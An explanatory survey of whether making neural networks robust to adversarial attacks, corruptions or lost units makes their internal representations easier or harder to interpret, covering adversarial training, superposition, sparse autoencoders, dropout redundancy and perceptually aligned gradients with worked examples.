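# Is There a Tradeoff Between a Neural Network's Robustness and the Interpretability of Its Representations?

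## Kinds of robustness and kinds of interpretability

Engineers want neural networks to be both robust and interpretable, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A robust network keeps giving the right answer when its input is noisy or designed to mislead it, or when some of its parts fail. A person can understand how an interpretable network works, either by seeing which parts of an input affect its output or by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers who have studied both properties in the same networks have found mixed results.

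Two experiments from 2018 seem to conflict, because one way of making a network robust made it easier to interpret and another made it harder. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs. They then used the networks' gradients to picture which pixels most affect the error. These pictures showed edges and other recognisable parts of the image, while those for an ordinary network looked like noise. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained an image network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. In the layer with the added dropout, far fewer neurons matched a concept that people can name.

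Both results can be true, because the two groups dealt with different kinds of robustness and looked for interpretability in different places.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In image networks, "unit" usually means a whole feature map, which is one pattern detector applied at every position in the image. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse.

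A layer with four neurons produces four activations, which mark a point in a four-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in that space, so the activations are the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The paper describes this as a substantial claim supported by good evidence, but acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. A feature's direction does not have to align with the axis of a single neuron.

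### Robustness to attack, to noise and to damage

A network is adversarially robust if its output stays correct even under the worst possible small change to its input. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than some small amount ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, sets ε at 8/255 of the brightness range for the small images in CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

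Computing that share exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, so researchers attack the network and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. This is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it. Weak attacks therefore make a network look more robust than it is. Zero gradients have the same effect, because most attacks rely on the gradient. The benchmark excludes networks with zero gradients and uses AutoAttack, a package that runs four different attacks in turn.

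The usual way to get adversarial robustness is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the altered image inside a small ball around the original. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

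In practice, the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered images. The comparison is a standard model, which is a network trained without the attack.

Corruption robustness concerns ordinary noise, blur or a shift in the data, with no attacker involved. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as a network's average accuracy over changes that occur in practice, whereas adversarial robustness is its minimum accuracy over all allowed changes. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates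 over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

ResNet-50 does better on this score than the earlier AlexNet (76.7 against 100), but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. A robustness score that doesn't adjust for accuracy on clean images can therefore mostly measure that accuracy.

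Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 image models in *Beyond Accuracy*, dividing each robustness score by clean accuracy. They found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness. In 11 matched comparisons, adversarial training raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.52 but did not significantly change the corruption score, which went from 0.66 to 0.62.

Robustness to lost units is a network's ability to keep giving the right output when it loses neurons, layers or other components. Researchers test it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and observing how the network behaves. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set growing random groups of units to zero and plotted accuracy against the number removed. A curve that stays high for longer means a more robust network,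 and the area under it gives a single score. The results depend on the details of the procedure. For instance, fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero.

Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a single unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed one unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises places, accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on the class "youth hostel" fell by 23%.

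### Four places to look for an interpretation

A gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. Drawn as an image, it shows where the network is sensitive. Gradients are perceptually aligned when they look to people like meaningful parts of the picture. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye, after only rescaling and clipping the values. Gradients are one tool of attribution, which assigns shares of an output to inputs, features or components. They show which pixels matter but not how the network gets from those pixels to its answer.

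For single neurons there are numerical scores. Zhou and colleagues took one from *Network Dissection* (2017): compare the region of an image where a unit is active with the region that human annotators have labelled as, say, a bed, and divide the area common to both by the area that either covers. The unit's score is its best match among 1,198 concepts. Another score is class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

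where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. The result runs from 0, for a unit that treats all classes alike, to 1, for a unit active for one class only. Morcos and colleagues point out a weakness: a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, however useful it may be.

Many neurons do badly on such scores because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. This led researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms of networks, to shift their focus from neurons towards feature directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers moved from inspecting neurons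 by hand to using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which by mid-2024 were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

An SAE is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. People try to name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to estimate how many features a network represents. Good SAE scores can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

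A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations and watching the output.

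Research on circuits relies on interventions of this kind. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces some behaviour, and its faithfulness is the share of the full network's behaviour that it reproduces. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measures readability by the number of connections a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness, since fewer connections leave less to understand. These interventions are less reliable in networks with redundant components, because removing one component may change little if another holds the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this criticism of studies that ablate one neuron at a time.

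### Redundancy, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Whether making a network robust to damage also makes it harder to interpret depends on three notions that are easy to confuse. A small example shows how they differ.

Take a layer of four neurons that stores two features, A and B. Feature A lies along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and feature B along (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the four activations are

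(a + b)/2, (a + b)/2, (a − b)/2, (a − b)/2.

Every neuron responds to both features, so all of them are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, because their overlap (the sum of the products of matching entries) is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0. A later layer can therefore recover a exactly by reading along A's direction, and b exactly by reading along B's.

If we now remove the fourth neuron while only A is present, at strength 1, the activations become (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Reading along A gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4 instead of 1. Reading along B gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4 although B is absent, so a quarter of A has leaked into B. A later layer that adjusted to the damage could still recover both features exactly, since the first activation plus the third is a, and the first minus the third is b. The fourth neuron was redundant because its activation always equaled the third's.

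By contrast, a layer that stores one feature per neuron holds four features that anyone can read off the neurons, but losing the fourth neuron deletes the fourth feature and leaves the other three untouched.

Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Three features fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, a triangular arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in small trained networks. Each pair then has an overlap of −0.5. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, a false signal known as interference. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU removes these negative readings, so recovery is perfect as long as only one feature is present at a time. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is present,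 so the arrangement is useful only when features are rare.

| Arrangement | Polysemantic neurons? | Overlap of features | Effect of losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, one per neuron | No | 0 | One feature gone, three intact |
| Two features, each spread over all four neurons | Yes | 0 | Both weakened and mixed, both recoverable |
| Two features, each copied into two neurons of its own | No | 0 | One feature at half strength, no mixing |
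| Three features at 120° in two neurons | Yes | −0.5 | One feature gone, or two that look alike |

The third row shows that redundancy does not have to make neurons polysemantic, because plain copies protect a feature and leave each neuron with a single meaning. But copying reduces the number of features the neurons can hold, so four neurons that could have held four features now hold two.

These properties can occur separately, though the literature often treats them together. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), for example, gives superposition as the hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. It may often be the cause, but Shi and colleagues stress that rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes also makes neurons polysemantic, with no overlap and no loss of information. The properties seem to vary separately in real networks too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation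 of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores redundancy and polysemanticity separately, reports more redundancy in the large ResNet101, and suggests that the narrow ResNet18 is more prone to polysemantic neurons. So when dropout reduces the number of nameable neurons, we can conclude that features no longer line up with neurons, but not that the features overlap more or that an SAE would fail to find them.

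### What would count as a tradeoff

Robustness and interpretability trade off if, among all possible networks of a given size and accuracy, the highest attainable interpretability falls as the minimum required robustness rises. The networks people have actually trained may be far from this limit, in which case both properties can improve together for a long time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a tradeoff in this strong sense, though between robustness and accuracy. In their model, each example has one strong clue that agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak clues that are nearly useless alone but almost always right when averaged. An attacker who shifts every clue slightly can make the weak ones look as they would under the opposite label. The attacked example then looks like a genuine example of the opposite label whose strong clue is wrong. A highly accurate classifier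 must classify these genuine examples correctly, so it misclassifies the attacked ones. Any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, however much data it was trained on. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Correlations across models cannot establish a tradeoff. Among the 326 models of Hesse and colleagues, accuracy and adversarial robustness are positively correlated, but larger models tend to have more of both. In the 11 matched comparisons, adversarial training cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Differences in size or training data could likewise hide a real conflict between robustness and interpretability, or make one appear where there is none.

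Matched pairs are much better evidence, but they only show the losses from one method. Hesse and colleagues also looked at a long training recipe, A1, that raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 without reducing accuracy, although corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06. Because accuracy falls with one recipe but not with another, greater adversarial robustness does not necessarily reduce it.

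The evidence on interpretability is thinner, partly because interpretability is hard to score. Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their nine measures because any score depends on the explanation method, which may behave differently across architectures. The closest thing to a controlled test in a language model is *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, which trains a standard and a robust version of GPT-2 Small from the same starting copy and matches them for competence at the same task before comparing their internals.

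## What theory predicts

Two theoretical arguments imply that adversarially robust networks should be easier to interpret than standard ones. A third implies that networks robust to the loss of units should have neurons that are harder to interpret.

| Argument | Robustness | Interpretability | Prediction for robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training stops a network from using faint patterns that people cannot see | Adversarial | Input gradients | Easier to interpret |
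| Overlap between features lets an attacker combine many small changes | Adversarial | Feature directions | Easier to interpret |
| Protection against losing neurons requires redundancy | Lost units | Single neurons | Harder to interpret |

Each argument also needs a step that its mathematics does not cover.

### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues prove their theorem for data with one strong feature and many weak ones, where "feature" means a property of the input, whether or not a network represents it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

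With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves this average across zero, making its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

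The theorem covers every possible classifier. Let u be a classifier's error rate on ordinary examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is

δ = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Under attack, an example whose strong feature was right passes for a genuine example of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get the genuine one wrong, which happens at rate v. The same reasoning applies to the remaining examples with u in place of v, so

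robust accuracy = p·v + (1 − p)·u.

For a given δ, this is highest when all the errors fall on examples whose strong feature is wrong, so that u = 0 and v = δ/(1 − p). Robust accuracy is therefore at most δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which gives the limit of 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy and to 95% at 95% ordinary accuracy. A classifier reaches this last limit by using the strong feature alone. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to do this, giving every weak feature zero weight.

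Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real images contain such weak but useful features. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each x. In the example above, the attack lowers this average from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak one.

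*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tests whether non-robust features help with real images by altering each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigns it to another class, then giving it that class as its label. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet when the new classes were chosen at random, a fresh network trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a second version, all images from one class received the same wrong label, so their visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%.

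They also ran the reverse experiment. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and changed it until it produced the same activations in the last hidden layer of a robust network. A network trained normally on the resulting images had considerable adversarial robustness. Both results suggest that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data rather than a fault in training.

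On this account, a standard network's gradients look like noise because they reflect its sensitivity to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. Adversarial training should remove the network's reliance on these patterns, leaving gradients that reflect the patterns people can see.

They proved a version of this for two classes that form Gaussian clouds of points. The gradient of the best ordinary classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ, where μ and −μ are the centres of the clouds and Σ is their covariance. In effect, the classifier divides the difference between the centres along each direction by the variance there, so a faint but consistent difference gets a large weight. If the centres are ±(1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the gradient points along (1, 20), which is 76 degrees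 away from the line between the centres. Robust training replaces Σ with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With λ = 10 the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the angle falls to 49 degrees. Their theorem is about the worst choice of μ, for which robust training improves the alignment.

The claim that robust features will be recognisable to people is an assumption, because the theorem does not require the strong feature to be something a person would notice or could name. Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that also ignores them should be closer to human vision. But two systems can ignore the same changes and still rely on different evidence. Ilyas and colleagues think that making networks both robust and interpretable will require explicitly building human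 priors into training.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this assumption matters. The paper measures how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. An attacked image therefore cannot match a genuine image of another class, although it can in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The paper also proves that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. The attack can move an image up to 0.031 away from its own class, but the image stays more than 0.18 away from any other class.

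However, that classifier would have useless gradients. The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any pixel, so for a finite set of images the classifier's gradient is zero except at one or a few pixels. A perfectly robust classifier can therefore have gradients that show no recognizable pattern. If the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful, something about those networks or their training must contribute to this, in addition to robustness.

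Yang and colleagues showed that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a setting where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes exponentially more data. They also found faint directions in image data that help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones, which fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

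Others doubt that non-robust features explain most attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, since generally useful features should support good representations as well as good classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. To the extent that attacks are of this kind, fixing them would not change which evidence the network uses, so there would be no reason to expect its gradients to become more meaningful.

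### Interference between overlapping features

The second argument is about how a network stores features. Elhage and colleagues point out that, without superposition, a network's reading of its first feature depends on the features with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use all the small entries at once to change that reading.

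Suppose 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can change the features by a total length of 1. Pushing one of them by 1 adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the target. Pushing all 100 by 0.1 has the same total length, √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, but adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can suppress small false signals with a negative bias. A bias of −0.2 would remove the 0.1 but only reduce the 1.0 to 0.8.

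The argument applies much less to corruption robustness. If the 100 pushes have random signs, as in noise, they mostly cancel and typically change the target by about 0.1. Ordinary images also activate few features at a time, so they usually cause little interference.

Pushing the target feature itself by 1 would add 1.0 as well. The difference is that this push adds real evidence for the target, so the right answer may change too. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the distinction precise in a small linear network, where each input value is evidence for one class. The network turns an input x into activations h = Ex and gives class c the score w_c·h. The change of fixed length that most raises class b over class a is proportional to

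Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

After training, the network represents evidence for a class i along nearly the same direction, w_i, that it uses to compute the class's score. The attacker therefore changes that evidence in proportion to w_i·(w_b − w_a). If w_i is at right angles to both w_a and w_b, the attacker does not change the evidence for class i. If all the class directions are at right angles to one another, the attacker can change the network's answer only by changing which class has the most evidence, and then the new answer is correct.

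The amount of overlap has a convenient measure. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and the capacities in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions. For directions of length 1 it equals 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps with other features. The most that an attacker can add to the target by pushing other features, with total length 1, is √S. In the example S = 100 × 0.1² = 1, which gives a capacity of 1/2 and a largest push of 1.0.

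This much overlap is not unusual. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, an average of at least (d − m)/m per feature. A layer with twice as many features as dimensions therefore has an average S of at least 1, as in the example. They warn that this bound concerns geometry and linear readings, so it does not by itself give the error of a network with ReLUs.

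If attackers exploit overlap between feature directions, adversarial training should reduce that overlap. Readings along feature directions would then contain fewer false signals, and if the network reduces overlap by storing fewer features, an SAE would have fewer to find. Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because they represent fewer features, and might be more interpretable. Individual neurons might still be hard to interpret, since feature directions at right angles to each other can still be rotated away from the neuron axes.

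A network might also become robust by changing how its features overlap, without storing fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis describe ordinary training as reducing average interference and adversarial training as reducing worst-case interference, though they offer this as an intuition, not a derivation. An arrangement with less worst-case interference might not be any easier to interpret.

The relabelled-image experiment does not show which of the two arguments is right either. Ilyas and colleagues take its success as evidence of useful patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the altered images activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, and that a new network can learn from these. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how much it overlaps with the directions that decide the answer.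 The two accounts differ on what a wider layer should do. It could reduce overlap and so remove vulnerability caused by interference, but standard training would still reward the use of faint patterns in the data. Tests in small networks support the interference account on this point, but Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the features in its data are all at right angles to one another. In their setup, each input is the sum of a few such features. Ordinary training gives a two-layer ReLU network near-perfect accuracy on this data but almost no adversarial robustness, even with unlimited data. The weakness comes from gradient descent, which gives each neuron a small amount of weight on almost every feature,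 in what they call a dense mixture.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on each of the others. An ordinary input with 25 active features of strength 0.2 and random signs typically adds about 0.005 through these small weights. An attack of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the features, adds 0.05, ten times as much.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training removes these mixtures and makes the network robust. In their account, it cleans up a small part of each existing feature, rather than teaching the network new robust features or deleting non-robust ones. They found a similar pattern in ResNet-34, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42% while most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. Their account still predicts that robust networks are easier to interpret, and extends the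 prediction to single neurons, but it gives no reason to expect fewer features.

Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust on this data, although they easily reach high ordinary accuracy. A network needs nonlinear units to ignore many weak signals. Choosing a model simple enough to understand as a whole, such as a linear classifier, would therefore mean giving up adversarial robustness here.

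### Redundancy as an error-correcting code

The third argument concerns the loss of neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer with dropout as an erasure channel, a line that either delivers a symbol intact or loses it and marks the gap. Information theory gives the amount of information that can reliably get through such a channel. If m independent neurons can each carry C bits and dropout switches off a fraction D of them, the layer can carry at most

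(1 − D)·C·m bits,

and it can come very close to this limit. The small shortfall arises because an erased neuron shows a zero, so the code cannot use zero for anything else. A neuron with 256 possible values has 255 left, which reduces its capacity from 8 bits to 7.994.

Redundancy matters more as the network gets deeper. Without it, each layer with dropout loses a fraction D of the remaining information, so only (1 − D)^N of the original is left after N layers. With 50% dropout and ten layers, that is about 0.1%. If each layer can restore the message before passing it on, the ten-layer network has the same capacity as a single layer with dropout, which is 50%.

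The simplest redundant code stores several copies of each feature, so each neuron still represents a single feature. With five copies of each, a layer of 100 neurons can hold 20 features, and 50% dropout removes all five copies of a given feature with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Reducing that probability to 0.1% requires ten copies, which leaves room for only 10 features.

But copying wastes space. The capacity formula allows the layer to carry half of what it could carry without dropout, or about 50 features' worth. To get near this limit, a code has to mix features within neurons. Take two features with strengths a and b, and three neurons with activations

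a + b, −a + b, −2b.

If any one neuron is lost, the other two are enough to recover both a and b. Copying each feature would take four neurons to give the same protection. The drawback is that the first two neurons respond to both features.

As in the earlier four-neuron example, the directions are still easy to read. Feature a lies along (1, −1, 0), and feature b lies at right angles to it, along (1, 1, −2). Marshall and Kirchner also distinguish between single neurons and the whole layer. Redundancy discourages codes in which each neuron has one meaning, but it is unclear whether it makes a whole layer easier or harder to interpret.

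Redundancy might even make a network's representations easier to read. In one constructed task, a network receives a prime p, a number g and a number x, and outputs g^x mod p. If the last layer keeps only the output, recovering x from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is as hard as breaking a form of encryption and has no known fast solution. A less compact code might have kept x as well. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a code without redundancy can be very hard to read, and redundancy moves a network away from that extreme.

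The argument is weakest where it moves from what a code could achieve to what training finds. The theorem gives a limit on capacity, and a network may stay far below it. A network with more neurons than it needs could simply repeat the same information across several of them. The theorem also assumes that the receiver can tell which neurons are missing. In a ReLU layer, inactive neurons also output zero, so the next layer cannot easily distinguish them from missing ones. The next layer's weights are also fixed, so it cannot freely change how it decodes the signal after each loss. These limits may favour averaging over many neurons instead of more complex codes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dropout makes real neurons polysemantic.

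### What both kinds of robustness cost

Both kinds of robustness use up capacity, but they need not affect interpretability in the same way. Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a network should divide its capacity in a small model with quadratic neurons. It should give capacity to each feature until a little more would reduce the loss equally for all of them. The most important features get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share. In their model the best capacity for feature i is

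C_i = ((k − 1)·v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here v_i is the feature's importance, and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The kurtosis k is high when features are usually absent but strong when present. When k is 3 or less, no features share.

For example, suppose k = 9 and a layer has two neurons for four features, whose importances are 2, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.2. The formula gives capacities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with λ = 1. The network represents three features, two of which overlap.

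Now suppose attacks make any overlap too harmful. The network has to drop one of the two middle features and give the other a full dimension, leaving two features instead of three, each easy to read. If redundancy takes up one of the two neurons instead, the capacities become about 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The most important feature no longer has a dimension to itself, so all three remaining features overlap. This is only an illustration, because the model includes neither attackers nor dropout, but it suggests that adversarial training pushes a network towards fewer and more separate features, while a need for redundancy can push it towards more sharing.

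The two kinds of robustness could even conflict. A layer with 100 neurons can represent 100 features without overlap. If dropout removes half of the neurons, those features have to fit into 50 dimensions. Shi and colleagues' bound implies that the feature directions, rescaled to length 1, then have an average S of at least 1. This is the amount of overlap that let an attacker add 1.0 to the target. To avoid it, the network would have to represent fewer features.

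In practice, training a network for adversarial robustness lowers its ordinary accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to 41.9%. If the robust network also represents less, it may be easier to interpret for that reason alone. A fair comparison therefore has to match networks on performance as well as size.

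## Gradients and generated images from robust vision models

The claim that robust networks are easier to interpret began in 2018, when Tsipras and colleagues published pictures of gradients. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, and called their experiments "only exploratory". In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues still treated the claim as unconfirmed, although much research already relied on it.

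### Images made with a robust network

A gradient shows how to change an image slightly. Following it for many steps produces a larger change, which is easier to judge by eye. Tsipras and colleagues started from a test image and used PGD to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than in training. The result looked like the original image with noise added when they used a standard network, but often looked like an example of another class when they used a robust one.

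Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied the same method to a network's internal activations. They trained a ResNet-50 against changes with a total length of up to 3, where length means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes (the L2 norm). Let R(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer for image x. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started from an image x₁ unrelated to the target x₂ and searched for the change δ that minimises

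‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖.

In a standard network, the search ended with an image that had nearly the same activations as the target but still looked like the starting image. In the robust network, the image came to resemble the target. It also did so when the search started from random noise, and when the target came from a class that was not in the network's training data.

They then limited how far the search could move from the starting image. A small change was enough to match the target's activations in the standard network, but a close match in the robust network required a change much larger than any used in its training. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behaviour far outside the small region around each image that it directly covers.

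A second experiment maximised the activation of one unit, R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ. In standard networks this usually gives meaningless patterns, so researchers add an image prior, a constraint that favours natural-looking results. They might shift and rotate the image at random during the search, or search only among images that a generative model can produce. The prior makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no prior, and the robust network still produced recognisable features. A given unit produced the same concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test images that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues could also add stripes to a photograph while keeping its content by stopping the search early.

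This second experiment is evidence about single neurons as well as gradients, but it relies on visual judgement, and the networks differed in accuracy. On the full ImageNet, where the pictures were similar, the robust network classified 57.9% of clean images correctly, while the standard network classified 76.1% correctly.

### Why the gradients look meaningful

By 2023, researchers were using the term "perceptually aligned gradients" both for gradients that highlight relevant parts of an image and for gradients that can be followed to generate new images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed one explanation for both in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023).

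Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. We can split any small change to an image into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part that leaves the surface, which adds something like static. The gradient splits in the same way, and because the two parts are at right angles,

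‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖².

If we add a tiny amount of random noise to the image, the average squared change in the output is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If we add only the off-manifold part of the noise, it is proportional to ‖∇f_off‖². For example, if the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 1, off-manifold noise causes 1²/(3² + 1²) = 10% of the average squared change that the full noise causes. So if off-manifold noise causes only a small share of the change, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, and such a gradient looks like a step towards another plausible image.

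Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, both along the surface and off it. But the network has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, whereas it can stop responding to changes off the surface with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues support this argument with experiments rather than a rigorous proof. It would explain how the perfectly robust nearest-neighbour classifier in Yang and colleagues' example can have useless gradients. The alignment would come from how training balances robustness against accuracy, and a classifier can be robust without being trained that way.

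The argument fits less well with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that faint patterns help networks classify real images. If those patterns are useful, ignoring them does reduce accuracy. The patterns may also count as "off-manifold" only because of how Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface. Their method used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and compression may well discard faint patterns.

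Some plausible changes to an image, such as replacing the grass behind a cat with sand, should not affect how a classifier labels it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that does not. They proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on the distractor. As a test, they added a letter "A" as a distractor to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

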